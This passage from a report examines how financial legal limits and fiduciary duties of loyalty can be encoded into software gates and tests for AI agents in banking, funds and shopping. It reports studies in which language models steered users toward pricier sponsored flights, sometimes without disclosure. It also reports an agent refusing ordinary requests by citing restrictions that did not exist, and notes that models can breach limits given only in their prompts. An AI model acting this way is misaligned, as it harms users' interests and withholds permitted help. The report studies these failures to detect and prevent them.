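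The software minimizes the score, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the penalty for each breach. In the example portfolio, the holdings above 5% added up to 39.98%, and Walmart was just below the threshold at 4.986%. If Walmart's shares had risen by about 0.3% while the others stayed still, its holding would have crossed 5% and the total would have jumped to about 45%. A regulator might reasonably ask whether such a breach was beyond the fund's control.

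The penalties also don't guarantee compliance. When Oliva and colleagues tried six values of λ₂ from 0 to 10, only the highest two produced lawful portfolios, because the reduction in risk from breaking the limit outweighed a small penalty. An institution can use an optimiser like this to find good portfolios, but it should then run the two tests on each one and reject any that fail.

The simplified version applies the 10% limit to each security instead of each issuer. The experiment drew its securities from the S&P 500, which includes two classes of Alphabet shares. Under the simplified limit, a fund could put 10% into each class, for a total of 20% in Alphabet.

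### One borrower or two?

In the US, Part 32 of the OCC's regulations, as published in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lets a national bank lend one borrower up to 15% of its capital and surplus, which is roughly its regulatory capital plus what it has set aside for bad loans. The bank may lend another 10% of capital and surplus if assets that are easy to sell, such as listed shares, fully secure the part above 15%. A bank with $200 million of capital and surplus therefore has a basic limit of $30 million.

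Suppose this bank has lent $18 million to a builders' merchant, and its AI agent proposes to lend $14 million to a haulage firm. Each loan is below the basic limit of $30 million. But if the law treats the two firms as one borrower, the total is $32 million, and the bank can make the second loan only if suitable collateral covers the $2 million above the limit.

The bank must combine loans in any of these situations:

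- **Direct benefit.** One borrower passes the money to the other, except in a genuine purchase at arm's length. Only the amount passed on counts.
- **One source of repayment.** The bank expects the same source to repay both loans, and neither borrower has other income that could repay its debts in full.
- **Common control and financial dependence.** The same person controls both borrowers, or one controls the other, and at least half of one borrower's yearly receipts or spending comes from dealings with the other.
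- **A joint takeover.** The borrowers are using the loans to buy a business in which they will own more than half of the votes.
- **The regulator's decision.** The regulator finds a "common enterprise" from the facts and circumstances of the transactions.

If one person owns both firms and $6 million of the haulier's $11 million in receipts last year came from the merchant, the merchant's share is 55% and the bank must combine the loans. If only $5 million had come from the merchant, the share would be 45% and the loans would not be combined under this test. The arithmetic is easy, but a company's accounts don't usually show how much it earned from each customer, so the bank has to ask.

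The last test has no formula. The OCC (1999) explained in a published appeal decision that a bank has to apply all five tests. Examiners had combined loans to six individual borrowers, and the bank disagreed. According to the OCC, the bank first took the matter to the regulator's lawyers, who concluded that the bank had broken the limit, and then appealed to the ombudsman. Software that treated the six as separate borrowers would have found no breach.

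A gate can therefore sometimes prove that the bank must combine two borrowers, but it can never prove that the bank may treat them separately. Often that proof isn't needed. If the haulier wanted $10 million instead of $14 million, the two loans would total $28 million, and the gate could allow the second loan without determining whether the firms were connected.

The same two companies can also count as connected under one rule and separate under another. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) compares Part 32 with Regulation O, which limits loans to a bank's own directors, executives and large shareholders. Regulation O groups a company with any insider who controls it, and owning 25% of a class of its voting shares is enough for control. Part 32 defines control similarly but also requires financial dependence. It separately limits loans to a parent and its majority-owned subsidiaries to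 half of the bank's capital and surplus, or $100 million in this example. A database with a single "same borrower" field would be wrong for at least one of these rules.

Regulators also find the unit hard to define. On 31 July 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed changes to Regulation O that would roughly quadruple most of its dollar thresholds. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Proposes Long-Awaited Modernization Of Regulation O Insider Lending Rules* (2026), the proposal also addresses index funds that become insiders by owning more than 10% of a bank's shares. Without special relief, as many as 2,047 companies in which such funds invest could count as their "related interests". A coder could update the thresholds in minutes, but the relief for index funds depends on a new definition of who controls a company.

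### What counts as a loan, and when

The amount that Part 32 limits can differ from the balance in a bank's loan ledger. A binding promise to lend counts toward the limit before the borrower has drawn any money. An overdraft also counts, unless the customer repays it before the bank closes its books for the day. If the bank sells part of a loan to another bank and the two share the credit risk in proportion, the part sold doesn't count.

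Promises to lend can produce surprising results. Suppose the bank has lent a customer $18 million and made a binding written promise to lend another $10 million. The $28 million total is within the limit. If the customer then asks for a new $5 million loan, a simple gate would block it because the total would rise to $33 million.

Part 32 instead disqualifies the promise, so it no longer counts as a loan. The total after the new loan is $23 million, which is within the bank's limit. But the bank can then lawfully advance only $7 million of the $10 million it promised, unless the customer repays something or the limit rises. The contract may still entitle the customer to the full amount. The gate should warn someone about this possible shortfall before the bank makes the new loan, even though that loan is lawful.

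The bank normally calculates its limit from its capital on the last day of the previous quarter, and the new limit takes effect when the bank files its regulatory report for that quarter or when the report is due, whichever is earlier. The limit changes immediately if the bank moves into a different regulatory capital category. If the bank loses $20 million of capital in May without changing category, its limit usually stays at $30 million until the second-quarter report is filed or due, and then falls to $27 million. A gate that used the latest capital figure would apply the $27 million limit from May, which may be sensible but is stricter than the statutory limit.

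Suppose the bank had already lent one borrower $29 million when the limit fell to $27 million. The loan was lawful when the bank made it, so under the regulation it is nonconforming rather than a violation. The bank's obligations then depend on why the loan exceeds the limit.

| Why the loan is above the limit | Status | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| It was above the limit when the bank made it | Violation | It should not have made the loan |
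| The bank's capital fell, or two borrowers merged | Nonconforming | Use reasonable efforts to correct it, unless that would be unsafe banking |
| Collateral that the loan relied on lost value | Nonconforming | Correct it within 30 calendar days, except in extraordinary circumstances |

A nightly report listing every loan above today's limit would mix all three. To separate them, the software has to store the limit, the borrower's other loans and the collateral's value on the day each loan was made. Without that history, the bank could not show that a $29 million loan was lawful when it was made.

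Part 32 requires all loans, even those within every limit, to be consistent with "safe and sound banking practices". A bank could lend $30 million to a firm about to fail and still pass the numerical test.

### When two actions share one cap

A bank's AI agents can have the same problem as the two agents that shared a £5,000 account. Suppose they may pay out at most 100 units in total and have already spent 20. Payments of 60 and 30 would each be within the limit alone, but together they would bring the total to 110. A shared counter doesn't prevent this if both checks read it before either payment updates it.

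Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, propose to check and count each payment in a single step, at the moment when the bank commits to it. Their full rule has nine conditions. A shorter version looks like this:

```
in one step that nothing can interrupt:
  if the agent's authority is current
     and any required approval matches this payment
     and spent + amount <= cap
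     and the bank could cover the possible losses
  then
     spent = spent + amount
     record "released", with the reasons
  otherwise
     record "held", with the reasons
```

The software holds whichever payment goes second. For example, if the payment of 60 goes first, 80 units are already spent when the software checks the payment of 30.

Kurz and colleagues prove that this rule keeps spending within the cap. Since no two steps overlap, all the payments and withdrawals of authority can be put in a single order. The total starts at or below the cap, and each payment goes through only if it would keep the total there, so no payment can push the total over the cap. Because of the same ordering, if the bank withdraws an agent's mandate before a payment commits, the check uses the new state and holds the payment.

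The proof assumes that every payment passes through the gate, that all the checks use the same up-to-date record, that the cap stays fixed and that no payment is negative. The shared record is the hardest to provide in a large bank, because systems in different places have to wait for one another. Kurz and colleagues don't measure this delay. Dividing the cap among the agents in advance, as with sub-mandates, would reduce it.

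The condition about losses works similarly but is harder to compute, because money set aside for one kind of loss may not be available for another. Suppose an existing payment could lose the bank 4 units and a new one could lose it 6. The bank has a general reserve of 4 and an insurance policy worth 6 that covers only the existing payment. The total cover and the total possible loss are both 10, but only the 4 units in the reserve are available for the new payment's possible loss of 6. In a grid of 576 such cases, a check that compared only the totals wrongly accepted 69.

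The researchers also tested the effect of relying on old information. They wrote 144 short histories in which something could change between the first assessment of a request and the final commitment, such as authority being withdrawn or an approval expiring. A separately coded reference program allowed release in 21 of the histories and blocked it in 123. Software that rechecked everything at commitment matched the reference program every time. Software that reused the earlier state wrongly released 23 of the 123 and wrongly blocked one of the 21.

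In another test, two payments of 40 units each shared a cap of 70 or 100 units, and the order of checks, commitments and disruptions varied. Rechecking gave the right decisions in all 624 schedules. Software that saved its earlier answers about available money, but rechecked everything else, got 188 schedules wrong. Saving the whole result of the first check produced 362 errors.

The researchers chose these cases to find weaknesses, so the figure of 23 out of 123 doesn't measure how often a real bank would make the mistake. The perfect scores are also limited evidence, because the reference program follows the same specification as the software it was checking and would share any mistake in that specification. No language model made decisions in the tests. The comparison is still a good argument against the common shortcut of saving the result of a slow check and reusing it a few seconds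 later.

Even with the software that rechecked everything, 56 of the 624 schedules ended with spending above the cap, because the cap fell to 30 after at least one payment of 40 had gone through. A fund whose shares rise or a bank whose capital falls has the same problem. No check at commitment could have prevented it, so it has to be remedied afterwards.

Statutory caps make the counter harder to design because it has to track the unit to which the law applies the cap. If two loan officers approve loans to the merchant and the haulier on the same morning, a separate counter for each firm will let both loans through, however carefully the software updates it. The UCITS limit needs one counter for the whole fund, because two orders for shares in unrelated companies can break it together. For example, a fund might have three holdings at 9.8% and two at 4.5%. Raising one of the smaller holdings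 to 5.5% would bring the total of holdings above 5% to 34.9%, but raising both would bring it to 40.4%, which is over the 40% limit.

### Limits a broker must set for itself

Some laws require an institution to set a cap but let it choose the number. One is SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, which requires a broker to set a threshold for each customer that trades through its market access and one for itself. The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they appear to duplicate other orders.

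The threshold applies to the exposure from all orders, including unfilled ones. Suppose a customer has a threshold of $10 million and its AI agent sends twenty orders of $1 million each within a second. If the broker counted only completed trades, the customer's exposure would still be zero when the orders arrived, and all twenty would pass. If the broker counted each order as it arrived, it would stop the eleventh.

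The thresholds must be "appropriate", and software can't determine whether they are by comparing orders with them. A $10 billion threshold for a customer with $5 million would never block anything. The broker has to choose a sensible figure, review its controls regularly and have its chief executive certify them each year. With narrow exceptions, the controls must also be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so the broker has to check a fund's orders itself even if the fund has excellent checks on its own trading agent.

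In 2013 the SEC brought its first case under the market access rule, against the broker Knight Capital. A faulty software update had sent millions of orders into the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. One account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. An AI agent whose limit appears only in its prompt presents a similar risk, since models sometimes breach position limits they have been told about.

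### Acts beyond an institution's powers

A cap limits how much an institution may do under a power it has. Some institutions, including many public bodies, have only the powers that statute gives them, and any act outside those powers is unlawful, whatever its size.

In the 1980s Hammersmith and Fulham, a London council, entered into hundreds of interest-rate swaps with banks. In a swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a notional sum that neither lends to the other. For example, on a notional £10 million, a council might receive a fixed 10% a year and pay the market rate. It would gain £200,000 a year if the market rate were 8% and lose £400,000 if it were 14%. The notional sums in the council's swaps came to about £6 billion, while its debts were about £390 million. Interest rates then rose sharply.

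The council's auditor, Anthony Hazell, asked the courts to declare the swaps unlawful. No statute mentioned swaps, so the banks relied on section 111 of the Local Government Act 1972, which lets a council do things that are "conducive or incidental to" its functions. Councils had the power to borrow, and the banks argued that swaps helped councils manage the interest on their debt.

In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council* (1991), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the council had no power to enter into any of its swaps. The first court had also held that all the swaps were unlawful, but the Court of Appeal had disagreed in part, holding that a council could use swaps to manage the interest on its real debts but not to speculate. The House of Lords reasoned that Parliament had set out detailed rules for council borrowing, and that an activity was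 not incidental to borrowing just because it was useful or profitable.

The Court of Appeal's version would have been difficult to encode because the gate would have had to take account of why the council wanted each swap. The final ruling is easy to encode because the gate only has to detect and block swaps. Before 1991, however, a coder could not have determined from the text of section 111 which version was right. A gate that limited the council's total exposure would have approved small swaps, which were as unlawful as large ones.

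The ruling also covered swaps that the council had made to reduce its risk after the auditor raised concerns. A gate that lets through transactions because they reduce risk, as with the fund that sells shares to get back under its limit, is therefore safe only if it also checks that the institution has the power to make them. The banks could not enforce the contracts, even those on which they were owed money, so a bank whose AI agent trades with public bodies needs to check the other side's powers as well as its own.

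Some current rules still depend on purpose, as the Court of Appeal's version did. Under the UCITS Directive, a feeder fund, which invests at least 85% of its assets in one other fund, may use derivatives only for hedging. A gate could require each derivative to offset something the fund holds. That would block derivatives that were speculative from the start, but a hedge would become speculative if the fund later sold the holding and kept the derivative. The gate would have to repeat the test whenever the fund sold a holding.

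For most transactions, checking against a list is better than asking an AI agent to state its purpose. A public body can list the types of transaction the agent may make, with the statutory power for each and the date a lawyer last confirmed it, and the gate blocks anything else. The dates are important because powers change. Since the Localism Act 2011, English councils have had a general power to do anything an individual may do, subject to restrictions in other legislation. A council that wanted to use swaps today would need fresh legal advice, and a gate that still applied the 1991 ruling automatically might block something that is now lawful.

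## The duty of loyalty and conflicts of interest

An institution can have the power to make a deal, stay below every cap and still make the deal for the wrong person's benefit. The shopping agent did this when it favoured the seller that had an arrangement with its operator. The duty of loyalty covers such conduct, but whether a decision breaches the duty depends on the reason for it, and a gate usually has a record only of the decision.

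The motives of human fiduciaries are hard to prove too, which is one reason for the narrower rules that courts have developed.

### Narrow rules that support the duty

| Rule | What software can test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No self-dealing | Whether the other party is on a list of the fiduciary's relatives and companies | An interest that nobody declared |
| No secret profit | Whether each payment the firm receives from a supplier matches one that the client agreed to | A benefit that bypasses the firm's accounts, such as a free holiday |
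| Separate accounts | Whether client money moves only between client accounts and approved payees | A promise to use client money as security for the firm's own loan |
| Disclosure | Whether the client received a notice naming the conflict before the deal | Whether the client understood it |

The rule on separate accounts is the most mechanical. At the end of each day, the money in a firm's client account should equal the total its ledger shows it owes to clients. If the ledger shows £2.4 million and the account holds £2.31 million, £90,000 is missing, and nobody has to establish a motive to detect the shortfall.

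Rules like these often forbid more than disloyalty. A trustee who buys a house from the trust at a generous price may have helped the beneficiaries, but in Maine the beneficiaries can still have the sale undone unless an exception applies. The court then doesn't have to work out what the trustee was thinking. A fiduciary can also obey the rules and still be disloyal. For example, an adviser can disclose a commission and keep client money separate, but recommend a fund because of the commission.

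### A pension ban and its exemptions

The US Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most pension plans run by private employers. Section 406, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Prohibited transactions* (2023), has two main parts. The first forbids a fiduciary to cause the plan to make certain deals with a "party in interest", a group that includes the employer, the plan's service providers, and many of their relatives and associated companies. These deals are sales, leases, loans, the supply of goods or services, transfers of plan assets, and some purchases of the employer's shares or property. The second part forbids fiduciaries to deal with plan assets in their own interest, to act for someone whose interests are adverse to the plan's, or to take payments for themselves from anyone dealing with the plan.

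Software can apply most of the first part using a register of parties in interest and a list of transaction types, but two phrases need more care. The ban covers "indirect" deals, so a gate that checked only the immediate buyer would miss the plan's sale of a building to a stranger who resells it to the employer the next day. The ban applies only if the fiduciary "knows or should know" that the deal is of a forbidden kind. A plan can treat everything in its records as known, but it may also be responsible for connections it should have discovered.

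The rule against taking payments is just as clear, but the plan's gate will rarely detect a breach. If a fund manager pays for a trustee's holiday, the money never passes through the plan's accounts.

A gate that applied only section 406 would soon stop the plan from working. The company that keeps the members' records is a party in interest because it provides services, so the ban covers the renewal of its contract. Exemptions in section 408 make ordinary business possible. The exemption for services, quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Unanimous US Supreme Court Sides With Cornell University Employees in ERISA Case*, covers "reasonable arrangements" for office space and for legal, accounting or other services that the plan needs, provided the plan pays no more than reasonable compensation.

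| Part of the rule | What the gate needs | Can software decide? |
|---|---|---|
| The other party is a party in interest | An up-to-date register | Yes, if the register is complete |
| The deal is of a forbidden type | The contract type | Usually |
| The plan needs the service | A view of how the plan should operate | No |
| The arrangement is reasonable | The contract terms and the alternatives | Partly |
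| The pay is reasonable | Prices for comparable services | Partly |

Suppose a plan with 8,000 members pays its recordkeeper $55 per member, or $440,000 a year. At renewal, other companies quote $38, $44 and $61. Software can report that $55 is within the range, but the $38 quote might leave out a telephone helpline that older members rely on, and the $61 quote might include investment advice that nobody uses. Someone has to compare the services before deciding whether $55 is reasonable. After that decision, a gate can check that the plan's committee recorded its reasons, that the contract is the version it approved and that the year's payments don't exceed $440,000.

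Under section 408(a), reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Exemptions from prohibited transactions*, the Secretary of Labor may also exempt further transactions or classes of transactions, with or without conditions. A coder therefore needs a dated list of exemptions and has to encode any conditions attached to each one.

In *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025), the Supreme Court decided who must raise an exemption in court. Employees claimed that Cornell's retirement plans had paid too much for recordkeeping and administration. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Clarifies ERISA Prohibited Transaction Pleading Standards* (2025) explains that the university relied on the exemption for services. According to the law firm Proskauer, the appeals court had required employees to allege that the deal "was unnecessary or involved unreasonable compensation". The Supreme Court unanimously rejected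 that requirement, so employees have to allege only the elements of the ban. Groom Law Group describes the exemptions as defences that the defendant must plead and prove.

The ruling concerns lawsuits, but it also suggests a sensible default for a gate. If the plan would have to prove in court that an exemption applied, its gate should hold the deal until the evidence is on file. That evidence may also help end weak claims early. Goodwin (2025) reports that the Court acknowledged the "serious" practical effects of its ruling and pointed to several remedies, including a rule that lets a judge order the employees to reply to the plan's defence.

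The reach of the exemptions is less clear. Groom notes that the Court's language suggests the exemptions can excuse breaches of the second part of section 406 as well as the first. Under the Labor Department's regulations, however, the exemption for services does not excuse self-dealing. A gate should therefore refer to a lawyer any deal in which a fiduciary has a personal stake, even if the price looks reasonable.

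### Comparing recommendations with and without the gain

When no narrow rule applies, a more direct test of loyalty is to change only the fiduciary's own gain and see whether the recommendation changes. This requires comparing several runs of the system, which a tester can do but a gate can't. The test is possible with software, but not with a human adviser, because software can handle the same client repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts.

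Let *x* stand for everything about the client and the available products, and *g* for what the firm earns from one of the products. If *p*(*x*, *g*) is the probability that the system recommends that product, the influence of the gain is

*p*(*x*, *g*) − *p*(*x*, 0)

For a system that ignores the firm's gain, this is zero for every client and every *g*.

Suppose two funds hold the same shares. Fund A charges 0.2% a year and pays the firm nothing. Fund B charges 0.9% and pays the firm a 3% commission on each sale. If the shares grow by 5% a year before charges, £100,000 becomes about £159,800 in Fund A after ten years and £149,500 in Fund B. The firm earns £3,000 if the client buys B. A tester runs the same client's file 1,000 times in each of four versions, with these invented results:

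| Commission on A | Commission on B | Runs recommending B |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6% |
| None | 1% | 31% |
| None | 3% | 33% |
| 3% | None | 1% |

The commission raises recommendations of B by 27 percentage points, from 6% to 33%. A tester who compared only the 1% and 3% versions would have found a difference of two points and might have concluded that the commission hardly mattered, so the test needs a version with no commission. The last row moves the commission to the better fund. If the system still recommended B a third of the time in that version, something other than the commission would explain those recommendations.

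Small tests can mislead because language models don't always give the same answer. With 100 runs of each version, a difference between 6% and 12% could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs of each, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

A firm could also make the comparison during ordinary work by running a second copy of the system without the commission and referring the case to a person if the two copies disagree. This would produce some false alarms. If each copy independently recommends B 6% of the time, they will disagree in about 11% of cases (2 × 0.06 × 0.94) even when the commission has no influence.

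It may be simpler to withhold information about the commission from the model. The model chooses a fund using only the client's information and the products' features, and a separate program then looks up the commission and adds the disclosure the client needs. The firm would still have to check for indirect clues, such as a database field that marks Fund B as a "preferred partner".

### What the comparison misses

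The comparison covers only the products on the list. Suppose the firm has left out a Fund C that holds the same shares, charges 0.05% and pays no commission. The system might choose A over B every time and look loyal, although the firm's interest had already affected the choice. Someone outside the sales department should draw up the list for the test.

Bias from training can also go undetected. A firm might train its model on recommendations its advisers made when Fund B paid them well. The model could learn to recommend B in a third of cases whatever the commission field contains, so the measured influence of the commission would be zero. Replacing the fund's name with an invented one would reveal a preference for the brand. A preference for features that commission-paying funds often share would be harder to find, and might require a comparison with advice from people who had nothing to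 gain from the recommendation.

The opposite error is also possible. If the firm passes half of its commission back to the client, raising the commission makes Fund B cheaper for the client, and a loyal adviser should consider that. The tester must keep the client's costs and benefits fixed while changing the firm's gain, which is difficult when one payment affects both.

A system can pass a test of whether commissions affect its recommendations and still give bad advice, for example by recommending the worst fund to everybody. Passing may not be a legal defence either. A trustee who buys trust property usually can't keep it by showing that the trust would have sold it to a stranger on the same terms.

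### Experiments with sponsored flights

Two groups of researchers ran experiments of this kind in 2026. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as assistants on a flight-booking website. The website earned a commission from certain airlines, and its instructions suggested but did not require that the model give those airlines priority. The user could choose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much.

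Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a high income and 49% of those who seemed poorer. In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and often didn't mention the sponsorship.

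These models now have successors, so the rates are out of date. The rates also measure how readily a model follows instructions to favour a website's sponsors, rather than any bias of the model's own. The distinction may not matter much for an institution, because its own staff write the instructions. An auditor looking for conflicts should read those instructions as well as the list of commissions.

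*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on twelve models, ten of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. A separate test on GPT-3.5 Turbo varied the website's commission and the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the recommendation rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points.

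The results do not show that the model was indifferent to its operator's interests, because even at 1% the instructions favoured the sponsors, as in the middle rows of the two-fund example. The effect of wealth is harder to judge. A rich traveller can more easily afford a comfortable flight, but this flight had a similar schedule and cost twice as much, so the model may have been more willing to overcharge people who could afford it.

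Maier and colleagues also tested remedies. An instruction from the website to serve only the customer reduced GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. A short request from the user to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one worked better. It cut the average for the open-weight models from 47% to 1% and eliminated sponsored recommendations from the two OpenAI models. The table probably accounts for only part of the improvement, because a request to pick the cheapest acceptable flight without making a table brought the open-weight average down to 2.4%. A clear criterion left the model little room to favour anyone, but pension investments have no criterion as simple as price. A firm could still require a complete comparison of charges before each recommendation, and a gate could check that the comparison includes every product on the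 approved list.

The measurements depended heavily on the model judge, a language model that Maier and colleagues used to classify the replies. On the same 1,000 replies, the sponsored rate was 47% with one judge, 65% with another and 71% with a third. In an early attempt, a judge with too little space to finish its answers gave a rate of 4.7%. An institution that tests its own system should have people check a sample of the classifications, or have the system return its choice in a fixed format that ordinary code can read.

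Some companies try to avoid the conflict by keeping advertising apart from advice. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT. The company said the adverts would be clearly labelled and separate from the chatbot's answer, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). An outsider could test whether the answers are independent by asking the same questions with and without an advertiser present.

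### Working out what the client's interests are

The comparison test can detect a conflict's influence without anyone defining the client's interests. To build a loyal system, or to measure how much a conflict costs, somebody has to define them. Benthall and Shekman propose a procedure with six steps for designing or auditing such a system:

1. Establish the context in which it acts and the duties that apply there.
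2. Identify its principals.
3. Assess their best interests.
4. Combine those interests if there are several principals.
5. Make the system loyal, by aligning what it does with the interests assessed.
6. Make it careful, by following the standards of the field.

The first two steps are legal questions that come before any technical design. The third may use a model that estimates people's interests from data, and a mistake here affects every later step. If a pension fund assumes that all its members want the highest growth, an agent can pursue growth with complete loyalty and still harm a member who retires next year.

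The fourth step raises the duty of impartiality. A fund's pensioners may prefer safe investments, while its 25-year-old members can wait out a bad decade. The trustee can treat the two groups differently, as long as favouritism and the trustee's own interests don't affect the balance. A comparison test can help here too. If one of the members is the trustee's daughter, the tester can put a stranger's name on her record and see whether the decision changes. Software can't determine the right balance between the two age groups, so the trustees have to choose it and explain their choice.

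### Writing down the manager's interests as well

The AI system in a wealth management firm takes its instructions from the manager, whose fees depend on what the client buys. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, propose to state both parties' interests openly. Their October 2026 model first removes any option that breaks the law or the client's mandate. It then removes any option that would leave either party worse off, according to the forecasts, than a basic reference service. From what remains, it chooses the option with the highest score:

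λ × (client's outcome) + (1 − λ) × (manager's outcome)

The client's outcome includes expected wealth, a penalty for risk and a value for good service. The manager's outcome includes net income from fees and the quality of the service. The weight λ is between 0 and 1.

Kurz and colleagues tested this on four constructed clients. The table compares the option the model chose for each client with the best option for that client.

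| Client's situation | Weight on the client | Client euros equal to one manager euro | Client's loss | Manager's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a business | 0.95 | 0.53 | €0 | €0 |
| Living on retirement savings | 0.90 | 1.11 | €1,190 | €3,062 |
| Owes money in another currency | 0.85 | 1.76 | €2,264 | €10,381 |
| Has a few large shareholdings | 0.98 | 0.20 | €1,178 | €6,656 |

In the last three cases, the model kept the portfolio that was best for the client but chose a more expensive level of service. The client's loss is smaller than the manager's gain partly because the model counts better service as a benefit to the client.

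Even with a weight λ of 0.85 on the client, the formula gives a euro for the manager more weight than a euro for the client, because it measures the client's outcome in units of 10% of the client's initial wealth and the manager's in units of 1%. One manager euro counts for as much as 10 × (1 − λ)/λ client euros, which is 1.76 when λ is 0.85. The formula would therefore count taking €100 from the client to give the manager €60 as an improvement. A reviewer who looked only at the weight could easily miss this.

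A gate that checked only the legal and mandate limits would also have missed a wrong weight. When the researchers passed the software a weight of 0.35 instead of the declared one, its choice changed in four of eight test situations, and every new choice still satisfied those limits.

The reference service, which held the client's money in cash for a 0.4% fee, provided little protection. In the test cases, it excluded no option that had met the other limits. When actual exchange rates and bond yields from 2022 replaced the forecasts, clients ended up €77,967 worse off on average than under the reference service, while the manager earned €8,816 more, an amount that didn't depend on the markets. The clients' shortfall doesn't measure disloyalty, since most of it is probably due to that year's fall in bond prices and the share returns were invented. But it does show that a minimum based on forecasts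 doesn't guarantee the actual result.

Kurz and colleagues have a good argument for including the manager in the formula. If it covered only the client's outcome, the manager's interests would still influence which services the firm offered and how much attention each case received. Nobody could review that trade-off because nobody would have written it down. A compliance officer can at least question the €10,381 in the table.

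Whether such a trade-off is lawful depends on the duty. ERISA requires a fiduciary to act solely in the interest of the plan's participants and beneficiaries. In the model, that duty would remove every option except those best for the client. The weight could then only break ties between options equally good for the client, and none of the losses in the table could occur. A fiduciary can still receive reasonable pay under terms agreed beforehand, but can't choose a more expensive service because it pays the fiduciary more.

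An investment adviser has more freedom under the SEC's interpretation, because a client can give informed consent to a conflict. To do so, the client would need to know roughly how much the trade-off might cost, and "we give your interests a weight of 0.85" gives them almost no idea. An adviser also may not put its own interests ahead of the client's, which is hard to reconcile with a formula that weights a euro for the manager 1.76 times as heavily as a euro for the client.

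The paper covers Switzerland, Germany and Austria, and its model applies their rules on clients' interests as limits before the weighting. The weighting can therefore affect the choice of product considerably if a coder translates those rules as requiring only a suitable product, but hardly at all if they are coded as requiring the best one available.

Kurz and colleagues also propose a review step that would close most of this gap. If the chosen option is worse for the client than the best one, the firm has to document a benefit to the client that the formula left out and that is at least as large as the loss. Otherwise the policy goes back for revision. Six of the eight test situations would have needed this documentation, but the simulation didn't include the review step.

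### Scoring an agent against a loyalty contract

A provider can also promise loyalty in a contract and then test whether its AI agent complies. Loyal Agents' *Agent Fiduciary Contract v0.2* is a model for such a contract. Under it, the company that runs the AI agent is the user's legal agent and must ensure that the software avoids self-dealing, discloses conflicts before proceeding and puts the user's interests first. The company must also ensure that the software carries out valid instructions, which the contract calls the primary duty.

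*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) tests these promises with 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. Seven scorers written in ordinary code check specific points, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation before buying something. A model judge then compares the whole reply with a description of what a loyal agent would do. In April 2026, Greenwood tested GPT-4o mini, by then an old, small model, with the contract's duties in its instructions. The model passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones.

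Very little of this result concerns conflicts of interest. The conflicts scorer applied to only two consumer scenarios and one business scenario, and the agent passed all three. If these were a random sample, an agent that mishandled 60% of conflicts would still have about a 6% chance of passing all three. One of the passes is doubtful. Greenwood expected the agent to disclose its links with sellers when recommending a television, and the judge gave the reply only 0.5 out of 1 because it did not do so explicitly.

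An earlier version of the scorer made the results look better than they were. In one scenario, the agent had to disclose a referral commission from a maker of project management software to be loyal. The scenario's data didn't mark the commission in a form the scorer could read, so the scorer returned "No compensation detected" and passed the agent. Greenwood corrected this, and the scorer now marks the scenario as not applicable. The confirmation scorer still has a similar problem. It passed the agent on all 47 scenarios, including some in which the agent refused to help and there was no purchase to confirm.

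In all seven failures, the agent refused a request it should have carried out. When a user asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, the agent replied that it could only make purchases from approved sellers. It refused to recommend a restaurant for a similar reason. An agent like this will rarely favour a sponsor, but it isn't serving the user either. Anyone who measures loyalty should therefore report such refusals alongside conflicts, just as they would report a gate's false blocks.

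Each scenario also tests only a single reply. In another of Greenwood's examples, the user wants a television for under $800 and the agent earns 3% on sales of one brand. If the agent recommends that brand and discloses the commission, the reply may look fine even if the commission affected the choice. The only way to find out whether it did is to run the scenario again without the commission, which the test data would make easy.

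### Who should owe the duty

A pension fund that uses an AI agent already owes its members a duty of loyalty. Someone who asks a shopping agent to buy a television often has no such protection, because the company behind the agent usually hasn't promised loyalty. Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none included a duty of loyalty and that they mostly left users responsible for relying on the output. OpenAI's agreement for business customers goes further, stating that the parties are independent contractors, not agents.

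Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argue that Congress should impose a duty of loyalty on both the developers who train the models behind AI agents and the deployers who offer the agents to users. It would apply first in fields such as finance and healthcare, and only within the task that the user delegated. They would require these companies to:

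- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- avoid steering users to their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
- use data from the interaction only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Software could enforce the consent requirement by blocking the action until consent is recorded, and a comparison test would provide evidence of steering. Somebody would still have to judge what counts as material harm.

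Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure alone is too weak, because users can't see which options the agent rejected and may not be watching when it acts. They also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, since a user who pays $30 too much for a hotel room is unlikely to find out and has little reason to sue. This is a good argument for involving regulators, who could require a company to run its agent with and without a commission. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, published in June 2026, would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers to the detriment of users, but it was still a discussion draft when the brief appeared.

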